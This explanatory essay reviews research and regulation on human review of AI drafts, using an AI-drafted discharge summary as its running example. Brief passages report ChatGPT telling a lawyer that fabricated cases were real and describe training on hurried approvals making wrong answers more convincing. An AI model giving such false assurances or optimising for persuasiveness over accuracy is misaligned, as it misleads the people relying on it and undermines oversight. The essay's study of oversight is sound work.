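Researchers have proposed responses to these failures that range from redesigning the interface to keeping generative AI out of some work. Most of these proposals are supported by argument rather than trials.

### Good reasons for relying on a draft

A doctor can accept a correct statement for a bad reason, such as how well it reads. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) therefore ask whether a user has adequate grounds for relying on a particular output. They set three conditions and treat each as a threshold, so doing well on one cannot make up for failing another.

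The first principle is epistemic humility. The system has to show where it stops being reliable, tell the user what to do about it, and keep doing both when the user questions it. In the invented discharge summary, a note beside the blood thinner might read "from the admission list; check the current drug chart". A general warning that AI makes mistakes would not count. ChatGPT did not meet the last requirement in *Mata*, where one of the lawyers asked whether its cases were real and it told him they were.

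Epistemic access means that the user can find the evidence for a claim, see why the system chose that source, and correct the output. For example, a link to the medication list from admission is not enough if the doctor can't see that the system ignored a later order to stop the drug.

Resistance to epistemic injustice means that the system does not discount what people know because of who they are. If it gave nurses' notes less weight than doctors' notes, it would be more likely to leave out the penicillin reaction, which a nurse recorded. Karnatak and colleagues cite IatroBench as evidence that models treat people differently. This 2026 test gave models the same clinical problems, worded as either a patient's question or a doctor's. Across five models, the doctor's version got more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient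 with the same problem got a generic referral.

Nobody has shown that reviewers catch more errors when a system meets these conditions, and Karnatak and colleagues do not say how much humility or access is enough. Their claim that all three conditions are necessary also seems too strong. A doctor who checks the blood thinner against the drug chart has good grounds for her decision even if the system is overconfident and undervalues nurses. She is then relying on the chart and not on the system, as verification requires. The conditions matter most for the statements she has no time to check.

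### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it means | How the doctor might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what happens | The software sends the summary before she can edit it |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | She never met the patient and can't reach the ward team |
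| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the task | She is at the end of a night shift |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Her manager judges her by how fast she empties beds |

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and theories of job design, links these conditions to features of the job. For example, a stimulating task helps people keep their attention, and a satisfying one makes good intentions more likely.

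Sterz and colleagues regard the first three conditions as sufficient for moral responsibility, so a hospital can't fairly put all the blame on a doctor for missing the blood thinner if it gave her neither the time nor the information to find it. People seem to share this view. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and less causally connected to it, than those with one. Making people answer for their decisions can backfire. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand because she can't explain what is wrong with it.

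The definition requires "sufficient" knowledge without saying how much that is. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness on the grounds that different kinds of work need different amounts. But after any missed error, one can conclude that the reviewer knew too little or wasn't attentive enough. A hospital can't use the definition to determine in advance whether 12 minutes will be enough.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, suggest an approach that a hospital could measure. They apply signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones (her sensitivity) from how readily she calls an output wrong (her response bias). The usual measure of sensitivity is

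*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false override rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle.

The warning banner raised a doctor's detection rate from 40% to 50% and her false override rate from 1% to 3%. She caught more errors because the banner made her more suspicious, but her *d*′, which measures how well she can tell true statements from false ones, fell slightly from 2.07 to 1.88.

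The theory can also be used to calculate how suspicious a checker should be. If 95% of statements are true, and missing an error does as much harm as wrongly changing a true statement, she should change a statement only when what she has noticed is more than 19 times as likely to occur with a false statement as with a true one. If missing an error does 19 times as much harm, she should change the statement whenever the evidence favours an error. The calculation requires separate items that are each right or wrong, so it doesn't cover omissions, such as a penicillin reaction that the output leaves out.

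*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers because there are failures that no single reviewer can catch. One person corrects individual outputs as they arrive, another looks for patterns across many outputs and has the system retrained or redesigned, and a compliance officer enforces rules and contracts. In the heart-sound experiment, few participants noticed that the AI had stopped giving right answers, but anyone comparing its recommendations with confirmed diagnoses would have noticed quickly. Gaube and colleagues also accept that human oversight is sometimes impossible, and that bad design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

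### Supporting reviewers and keeping their skills alive

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI wears down the abilities oversight needs. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, and users who no longer do the work lose the knowledge to judge it. Developers may then make this worse by training models on users' approvals, because tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries and the training produces more of them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on hurried people's ratings made wrong answers more convincing. This shows that something like this can happen, though nobody has yet measured it in agents at work.

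Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 countermeasures. Applied to discharge summaries, some of them would look like this:

- The doctor writes down which medicines she expects before the draft appears.
- The software won't send a summary that includes a high-risk drug until she has confirmed that drug separately.
- The hospital plants known errors, and a doctor who misses them gets a break, a different task or more training.
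- Doctors regularly write summaries without AI.
- The person who approves a draft does not benefit from its approval, and the hospital drops targets that reward volume.

Breaks, rotations and planted errors have an advantage over training people to be vigilant, because they still work when the reviewer hasn't noticed she is tired.

Unaided practice may also take less extra time than it seems. If a summary takes 20 minutes to write and 15 to check thoroughly, a doctor who writes one of her ten weekly summaries herself spends five extra minutes a week. The difference is larger only if she would otherwise have skimmed the draft. Whether one summary a week preserves the skill is unknown.

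Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. People also adapt to whatever their employer measures. If a hospital tracks how long each draft stays open, a doctor can leave one open while she makes a phone call.

Another objection is that people will learn to handle agents as they did search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users judge the documents a search engine returns but authorise the actions an agent takes, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Settling this would take studies that follow the same people for years, but *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes existing research as mostly short laboratory studies.

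### Limiting how much arrives

*Flow-by-Flow* treats review as a problem of capacity. Let *V* be the number of outputs that arrive in a period, *L* the time a reviewer needs for each, and *C* the total reviewing time available. Reviewers can check everything properly only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

If *C* is fixed and *V* keeps growing, eventually some outputs go unreviewed or each gets less time. There is some evidence of the effect from patent offices. When promotions left examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and fewer of those patents were valid.

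If the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Slowing the growth does more than hiring. At 15% growth, an office with twice the capacity it needs today would be overloaded in five years instead of 2.6.

The paper therefore proposes limiting how much reviewers receive. Software estimates the load of each submission by counting features such as claims, pages and references, without judging the content. The institution admits submissions up to a cap, and anyone who wants to exceed it has to wait. In simulations, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, though the advantage usually disappeared if the effect faded within about six years. The simulations used assumed growth rates, so the three-year figure is not an estimate for any real office.

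The argument also holds only if capacity grows more slowly than the load. If better machine checks let each reviewer handle 30% more every year, the overload would never happen. *Flow-by-Flow* answers that an AI verifier must itself be verified. But an office can test a checking program on a few hundred applications and then use it on many thousands, which takes far less work than having people review them all.

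*Flow-by-Flow* mentions arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, which in 2026 began allowing each person only two submissions a month. This rule does not limit how many people submit.

*Flow-by-Flow* leaves out AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because a hospital controls its own caseload. The inequality still supports three stricter rules that a hospital might adopt. A cap on caseload limits *V* for each reviewer. A ban on batch approval, in which one click signs several patients' documents, stops reviewers from cutting *L* to nearly zero. A ceiling on adoption limits how much of the work AI may draft.

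Suppose the doctor has two hours a week to check her ten summaries, and a thorough check takes 15 minutes. She can check eight. If the hospital caps her at eight and changes nothing else, two summaries go unsigned every week, and the backlog passes 100 within a year. The hospital therefore needs extra staff to check the rest, or some patients will go without a signed summary.

Even a temporary delay can harm patients. Suppose one draft summary in 50 contains a serious error, and a thorough check catches 80% of these errors while a rushed one catches 40%. For every 1,000 summaries, thorough checking would miss four serious errors instead of 12. If it also made 200 summaries late, the hospital would delay 25 summaries for each additional serious error it caught. That could do more harm than good if family doctors had to treat those 25 patients without knowing what changed in hospital.

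Capping AI adoption can make the overload worse. If a summary takes 20 minutes to write and 15 to check thoroughly, staff spend five more minutes on each one they write themselves than they would on checking an AI draft. A cap saves time only where checking takes longer than writing, or where AI has increased the number of documents.

### Measuring the reviewer

A hospital that follows all this advice still won't know how many errors its doctors catch. Planted errors can measure that, but a doctor who doubts everything would score well on a test that contained nothing else. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, proposes matched pairs of cases, one correct and the other identical except for a single altered fact. For the discharge summary, one version would record that the team stopped the blood thinner on day six, and the other would list it among the medicines to continue. Giving the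 two versions to different doctors would measure, on the same material, how often they catch the error and how often they wrongly override the correct version.

Lavinda has tried this only on a chatbot. In six conversations about chemistry results, ChatGPT found three of five altered facts when asked for a routine evaluation. It found the other two after the user mentioned that a teaching assistant had seen a problem, and it also raised speculative doubts about the correct case. In one conversation it identified a wrong unit but kept a conclusion that depended on it. A test of doctors should also score correction separately from detection, since a doctor can notice a mistake and still fix it wrongly.

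*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) suggests saving reviewers' time by matching the depth of review to the risk. For scientific research, it proposes automated checks for everything, human inspection of flagged items and random samples, and full review of high-stakes claims. A hospital with 1,000 summaries might apply this by fully reviewing the 100 that include high-risk drugs and a random 5% of the rest. Those 145 reviews would take about 36 hours, plus time for flagged items, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000.

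The random sample matters because it can reveal errors that the automated checks don't flag. But it would contain only 45 summaries, and even if none had a serious error, the true rate among the rest could plausibly be as high as 6.4%. The hospital would have to combine many months of samples to estimate the rate more precisely. The main risk is that the sorting would treat a summary with a serious error as routine. For example, a summary that omits a penicillin reaction would still look routine if it listed no high-risk drugs.

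For agents that carry out long tasks, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, calculate how far apart the checks can be. If each step is right with probability *p* when the earlier ones were right, and the chance that a whole stretch is right must be at least *τ*, the stretch can contain at most

ln *τ* ÷ ln *p*

steps, rounded down. With steps that are 95% reliable and a target of 50%, that allows 13 steps between checks. With a target of 90%, it allows two. Li and colleagues also want a check before any irreversible action.

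In their example, a task of 100 steps has eight checks, and the risk that at least one check leaves an error in place is below 4%, assuming each corrects 99% of the errors that reach it. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients corrected about a third of the errors. At that rate, the formula's upper limit on the risk rises from 4% to 96%. An organisation therefore can't know how far apart to put the checks unless it has measured what share of errors its reviewers correct.

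Mitchell and colleagues suggest a second reviewer for consequential actions. If two doctors each catch a third of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 56% but take twice as long. They would catch fewer if the second doctor checked less carefully after seeing the first one's signature, or if both found the same errors hard to see. In *Leiske*, a junior lawyer and a paralegal had both been assigned to check the citations.

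### Where nobody has time to check

All these measures need somebody with time to review, and there may not be anyone who has it when generative AI is used in weapons. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, calls for a moratorium on generative AI that controls, directs or guides weapons. The moratorium would last until developers can predict when such systems will hallucinate and have realistic places to test them.

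Her argument begins with the uncertainty of war. In 1991 the United States bombed an Iraqi plant that it said made biological weapons. The plant had a sign identifying it as a baby milk factory, and people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. A system that sometimes invents facts makes such decisions more uncertain. Adding a human supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because people who receive a lot of false information under time pressure tend to follow whatever the system recommends.

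Much of her evidence is out of date. She cites a test in which GPT-4 succeeded at about 12% of planning tasks, and says that generative AI struggles with mathematics, which is no longer true of the best systems. But her main point is that nobody can predict when a system will fail, and better average performance doesn't change that.

Cummings takes most seriously the objection that developers discover many failures only in real use. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, learned only once the cars were on the road how often they would brake for nonexistent obstacles. She proposes physical test ranges to address this problem. In a later analysis, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) prefers rigorous testing to an outright ban on AI in weapons generally, partly because the same technology runs household devices and aircraft.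 She still calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons. The human check she has in mind is certification of the weapon before use, much like validating a medical system instead of reviewing each of its outputs.

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, share her concern but propose safeguards around the model: hard limits that it can't override, stress tests on the worst cases, continuous monitoring and a fallback when something goes wrong. A maximum dose is a good example of a hard limit. A rule against striking schools is weaker, because it gives no protection if the target file describes the school as something else.

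Cummings also extends her claim to any system whose failure could directly or indirectly injure people. Taken literally, that would rule out AI-drafted discharge summaries. Her argument about supervision doesn't cover these, because there is usually time to check a summary against the drug chart. The case for a ban is much stronger for weapons that act within seconds, though it would be more convincing with a comparison of how often people make the same mistakes without AI.

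### Conflicts between the proposals

Measures that slow reviewers down use up the reviewing time that flow limits are meant to protect. If writing down the expected medicines adds three minutes to each check, the doctor can check only six summaries in the two hours instead of eight. Users also tend to dislike such measures, as the meal experiment showed, so a hospital that chooses tools by user satisfaction may well choose the ones that make review easiest to skip.

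Karnatak and colleagues suggest "calibrated friction", which slows the user down only where the evidence is weak or the stakes are high. They would trigger it with signals such as disagreement between sources, rather than the model's reported confidence, which is often high whether or not the model is right. This is the best available compromise, but it depends on the trigger detecting the problem. If the system found only the admission list, no sources would disagree about the blood thinner, so that signal would not slow the user down.

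Declining to answer questions can also make a system less useful. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA, a research assistant for policy professionals that declined 40% to 70% of questions when it had about 50 reports to draw on. Users took the refusals to mean that it wasn't very capable. With more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users began to read a refusal as information about the evidence.

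A ban on batch approval should apply across patients and not within one patient's record, so that reviewers can still see related actions together, as Mitchell and colleagues want. Errors are easier to notice when one patient's bleed, blood thinner and six-week blood test are on the same screen, and harder to notice when a reviewer signs ten patients' summaries with one click.

Separating roles is harder because the treating doctor, who remembers the patient's bleed, also gains from approving quickly. An independent reviewer has no such incentive but doesn't remember the bleed. A hospital could let the treating doctor sign and have an independent reviewer audit a sample, but most patients would then still depend on a doctor who has a reason to hurry.

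Caps on load mean that some people have to wait. If the load score counts pages, patients with the longest records, who are often the sickest, would score highest and could wait longest. *Flow-by-Flow* lists timely access and unequal burdens among the ethical concerns about its design. Waiting delays a patent applicant but could harm a hospital patient.

Trials can't yet settle these conflicts, because researchers have tested only parts of the proposals.

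| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Conditions for warranted reliance (Karnatak and colleagues) | Argued, with case studies as illustrations |
| Conditions for overseers (Sterz and colleagues) | Argued; one experiment measured how responsible people felt |
| Support for reviewers and their skills (Mitchell and colleagues) | Mixed trial results for judging first; no good trial of planted errors in AI drafts; the full package is untested |
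| Limits on flow (*Flow-by-Flow*) | Argued, and simulated with assumed growth rates |
| Known-good and known-bad cases (Lavinda) | Small pilot on a chatbot, none on human reviewers |
| Review by risk (Mo) and spacing of checks (Li and colleagues) | Argued and calculated |
| No generative AI in weapons (Cummings) | Argued from tests of older models and from self-driving cars |

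## What laws and professional rules require of the reviewer

Most measures researchers propose are optional, but many professionals already have a legal or professional duty to check what AI drafts for them. The rules differ on who owes the duty, and few specify how good the check has to be.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 covers human oversight. Its main duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, lists what the provider must enable the people overseeing the system to do:

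- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions
- "remain aware" of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it or stop it safely

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital doctor who reviews the output therefore has no duty of her own under Article 14.

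A provider can easily give the reviewer the power to override or stop the system. It can also easily make her aware of automation bias, but that may not help much. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors who received flawed advice still did worse despite 20 hours of AI training. Noticing malfunctions is harder, and few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed that the system was failing.

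*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer recognises automation bias. Because the legal provision concerns what the system's design enables, a provider could arguably comply even if most overseers missed most errors.

Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. An organisation could measure how well people check these identifications, because each one is either right or wrong.

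None of this applies yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists individually, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. By October, only one standard for high-risk systems had come out, covering quality management. According to the law firm Cooley, models already on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. Well after 2028, hospitals could therefore still be using tools that never had to satisfy Article 14.

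### Why much documentation software falls outside it

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk because of its product only if EU product-safety law covers the system, either as a product or as a safety component of one, and requires an outside body to assess the product. An AI scribe that only turns a conversation into a note often doesn't count as a medical device and so fails the first condition. Software in the lowest class of medical device generally fails the second, because its maker can assess it without an outside body.

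The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage but not clinical documentation in general. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the draft guidelines explicitly exclude from the triage category tools that manage appointments or transcribe emergency calls. The draft's guidance on products doesn't mention AI scribes. The Commission could still change the draft.

The July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also narrows what counts as a safety component. Software that only assists users, automates work or adds convenience has no safety function, but it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

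If the software that drafts a discharge summary also recommends a blood test in six weeks, it may well be a medical device that needs outside assessment, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act would then apply. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would have exempted medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the Council and Parliament agreed in May 2026 to keep devices fully within the Act.

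Whether software counts as a medical device or an office tool depends heavily on what its maker intends it to do. The blood thinner that the software falsely listed could cause another bleed either way, and the error would be just as hard for the doctor to find.

A hospital using software outside Article 14 still has a general duty under the Act concerning its staff's AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, but since the July amendment they only have to take measures to support its development. This change may make little difference to how many errors reviewers catch, since no good trial has shown how much AI literacy training helps them.

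### The American test for clinical software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. Software that makes recommendations to health professionals can qualify if, among other conditions, it lets them "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The developer has to meet this test. If the software qualifies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review it as a device, partly because health professionals are supposed to be able to check its recommendations themselves.

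The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It expects developers to explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how its logic works and what evidence supports it. It also considers the exemption poorly suited to urgent decisions, because the professional may not have time for any review. However, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements merely because software gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

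Whether a language model can pass depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical evidence, a model could cite a guideline and the relevant test results, and the doctor could judge the recommendation from those. If it means the process that produced the recommendation, no current language model can show it reliably, since the model's account of its reasoning is also generated text. The FDA asks for an explanation of the software's logic, which suggests that it wants some of both the evidence and the process.

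Even the medical evidence may not support what the model recommends. Ashoo cites a 2026 study in which the evidence supported only 60% to 65% of medical assessments by GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5. A doctor could find an unsupported assessment by reading the sources, but if the model had left out that the patient bled on day six, she would not learn it from them.

The test also concerns what the software enables doctors to do, so a product can pass even if they seldom review the basis of its advice. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients could read the original messages, but each error still got past most of them.

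The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. In its April 2024 policy, which Ashoo quotes, the Federation calls the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm that results. It accepts that doctors may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects them to interpret the output and justify their decisions. The policy is advisory, and each state's board decides how to discipline doctors.

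A doctor can often justify a decision without understanding the software. For example, she only needs the drug chart to justify her decision about the blood thinner. But nobody can guarantee that AI will cause no harm. Read literally, the policy is stricter than ordinary negligence law, which requires a doctor to take reasonable care.

### What regulators mean by verifying a scribe's note

Guidance on AI scribes relies even more openly on the reviewer. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents in English, 13 of them directly about scribes or AI-written clinical notes and the rest about related matters such as privacy, medical devices and professional conduct. The guidance on scribes generally treats the software's text as a draft until a clinician has reviewed it. Atiku calls this convention the "drafting fiction", by analogy with legal fictions, without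 implying dishonesty.

The official bodies agree that clinicians must check the draft, but they describe the check differently.

| Issuer | What it expects |
|---|---|
| Australasian Institute of Digital Health | The clinician confirms that the information is "true, accurate, and complete" |
| Ontario's privacy commissioner | Someone reviews the text for accuracy before it enters the record, and the software flags unreviewed text and prevents its disclosure |
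| Manitoba's medical regulator | The doctor must "verify and validate" AI-generated content |
| Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care | The clinician remains responsible for the summary's "quality and accuracy" |

Health bodies warn about different errors. The Australian Commission mentions invented diagnoses, missing treatment steps and confusion between "medication" and "mediation". Hywel Dda, a Welsh health board, warns that an AI scribe may turn "does" into "does not". NHS England mentions automation bias.

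Atiku's main criticism is that these duties are clear about who is responsible but vague about what the reviewer must do. The professional standards don't specify whether to compare the note with memory, a transcript, a recording or the patient's own account, and few of the documents on scribes state how long a careful review should take. A doctor who has just seen a patient can compare a short note with her memory in a minute or two, but listening to the recording of a 15-minute consultation would take about 15 minutes. She can realistically confirm that a note is "complete" only if she remembers the visit or has something to compare the note with.

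The required effort may also change over time. A testing programme in England found errors in summaries from every AI scribe it tried, and reported that accuracy varied as suppliers updated their software.

These findings apply only to official guidance. Atiku excluded documents from membership bodies such as the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which might well give more practical instructions. Atiku also coded the documents alone and discarded 344 of 714 initial classifications after rereading the sources, which shows care but also how much depended on one person's judgement. The quoted duties are easier to verify, and they do not explain how to carry them out.

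The documents also differ in legal force. Some come from regulators that can discipline a doctor, while others are leaflets or advice on implementation. The NHS in north-east London tells patients that its scribe "does not add anything directly" to their record, but this should reassure them only to the extent that the clinician's review catches the scribe's errors.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

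Lawyers have clearer duties, partly because courts have long required them to take responsibility for what they file. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the profession's existing ethics rules to generative AI. *From Process to Evidence* explains that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limitations, and should check its output as much as the tool and the task require. They may draw on others' expertise. The opinion is advisory, but the states' binding ethics rules contain similar duties.

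The opinion allows a lawyer to check less when earlier tests give her a "reasonable basis for relying" on the tool's results. This is sensible, but small tests can't justify much reliance. If she tries 20 research questions and finds no invented cases, the tool could plausibly still invent cases in as many as 14% of its answers. She would also learn little about its reliability on long briefs from a test on short memos.

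*From Process to Evidence* restates lawyers' duties in terms from research on automation. The duty to understand a tool's limits corresponds to calibration, and the duty to decide whether to accept its output corresponds to appropriate reliance. Checking in proportion to the task requires what Lee and See called specificity, because a lawyer has to know which tasks the tool does badly. The paper's main complaint is that nobody has measured how often lawyers accept correct output and catch wrong output, so lawyers have a duty to rely on the tool appropriately but lack the evidence they need to do it.

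Part 161, the New York court system's rule on AI-assisted filings, took effect on June 1, 2026. It includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. The model rule requires anyone who files a document prepared with AI, including people without lawyers, to "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes. By signing, the filer certifies that the review took place.

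A tenant representing himself could meet part of this duty by searching for each case in a free database, but he would find it much harder to judge whether a real case supports his argument. The paper notes that certification makes the signer responsible for the filing but doesn't show that the review was effective.

According to the paper, reviewing the text cannot reveal a missing legal authority even in principle, and finding one means redoing the work. It cites a New York judge who saw AI-assisted filings that omitted binding decisions. The problem is real, but the conclusion is too strong, because a lawyer can search separately for the leading cases without rewriting the whole brief. New York City's bar association similarly advises lawyers to supplement AI research with their own.

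The state's court system is stricter with its own judges and staff. Its interim policy describes general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research. Such a ban is easier to follow than an instruction to check carefully, but it also means forgoing any benefit from the tools.

Other American courts have disagreed about whether AI needs its own rule. In federal civil cases, a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies under Rule 11 that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts. Since 2023, some judges have also required certificates about AI. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed one in 2023 but dropped it in 2024. A certificate may remind lawyers to look up their cases, but it doesn't add much to their existing duty under Rule 11.

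In England, lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them. The High Court set out this duty in June 2025 in *Ayinde*, a judgment on two cases involving false citations, and said it also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The court called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure lawyers comply. In early 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, proposed relying mainly on lawyers' existing responsibility for the documents they sign, with a specific declaration about AI for some witness statements.

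The English duty is the easiest of these to meet because it specifies what to check the output against. It works best for catching invented cases and false quotations, and doesn't cover omissions.

### Frameworks for organisations

The Generative AI Profile from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance for organisations that supplements the institute's general framework for managing AI risks. *Human Oversight for Generative AI* summarises five of the oversight actions in the profile: organisations should have systems evaluated independently in proportion to the risk, adjust people's roles over a system's life, define acceptable uses, give users a way to report problems and seek redress, and anticipate misuse.

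For the discharge summary, this could mean that someone other than the vendor tests the software, and that someone at the hospital receives error reports and can withdraw the tool. Both would help a doctor with 12 minutes. But the five actions don't specifically call for measuring how many errors she catches, so a hospital could complete them all without finding out.

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which include the models behind current chatbots, makes more than 40 nonbinding recommendations to governments, technology companies and healthcare providers. It warns that automation bias could lead clinicians to overlook errors. It also recommends that governments require independent audits, after release, of models used on a large scale. Such audits could reveal errors that no single doctor would notice.

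The table compares these instruments as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Who has to act | Status | What a reviewer could realistically do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Law, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 | Override an output, but not reliably notice a failing system |
| US clinical software test | Developer | In force | Check cited evidence, but not how a language model reached its advice |
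| State medical boards' policy | Doctor | Advisory | Justify a decision, but not prevent every harm |
| Guidance on scribes | Clinician and employer | Varies by issuer | Compare a note with a recent visit, given time |
| Opinion 512 | Lawyer | Advisory | Check citations, but seldom know when less checking is safe |
| New York's model rule | Anyone filing | Applies where a judge adopts it | Rule out invented cases |
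| *Ayinde* | Lawyers and their managers | In force | Check the cited cases, but not find missing ones that way |
| NIST profile and WHO guidance | Organisations, developers and governments | Voluntary | Report errors to people who can act on them |

### The moral crumple zone

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person supervising it, even if that person seldom catches its mistakes.

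Green was writing about government decisions, where the software often returned a score or a recommendation. But the American test for clinical software fits Green's argument closely, because the assumption that a doctor can check the software helps keep it out of FDA review. Article 14 of the AI Act fits less well, because the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy and risk management, and human oversight is meant to address the risks that remain.

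In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish made a related argument that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

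A doctor who signs the discharge summary could be in the same position. The hospital chose the software and gave the doctor 12 minutes, and the vendor wrote the program that listed the blood thinner. But if the patient bleeds again, the doctor could be held responsible because she signed the summary.

The main defence of these rules is that a named person has a reason to check. If nobody is named, the vendor, the hospital and the doctor may each assume that someone else has checked. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer automation-bias errors than the others.

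Those students had the information they needed to notice the aid's mistakes. Accountability may make a doctor use her 12 minutes better, but it doesn't give her time to search the record for a missing penicillin reaction.

Elish's objection is therefore weakest for simple checks. A lawyer who cites an invented case could have looked it up in a minute, so it is fair to hold her responsible for not doing so. It is much less fair to hold a doctor responsible for an omission she could have found only by reading nine days of notes. Few of the rules distinguish between simple checks and laborious ones.

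Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public could review and reject the plan. In the discharge summary example, the hospital would first have to measure how many errors its doctors catch in the time it gives them. None of the instruments in the table clearly requires this.

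The proposal would delay useful tools as well as bad ones, particularly in small hospitals that can't run such tests themselves. Demanding perfect review of AI drafts would also be unfair when doctors' own summaries contain errors that nobody measures. A regulator could reduce both problems by accepting tests from similar hospitals and comparing the results with ordinary practice.

The law can also make the software's maker liable without releasing the reviewer from liability. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software as a product and don't require an injured person to prove that its maker was at fault. Under these rules, a patient harmed by the false entry for the blood thinner might have a claim against the maker as well as the hospital. She would still have to show that the software was defective, and the maker could reply that it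 always meant users to check the draft before using it.
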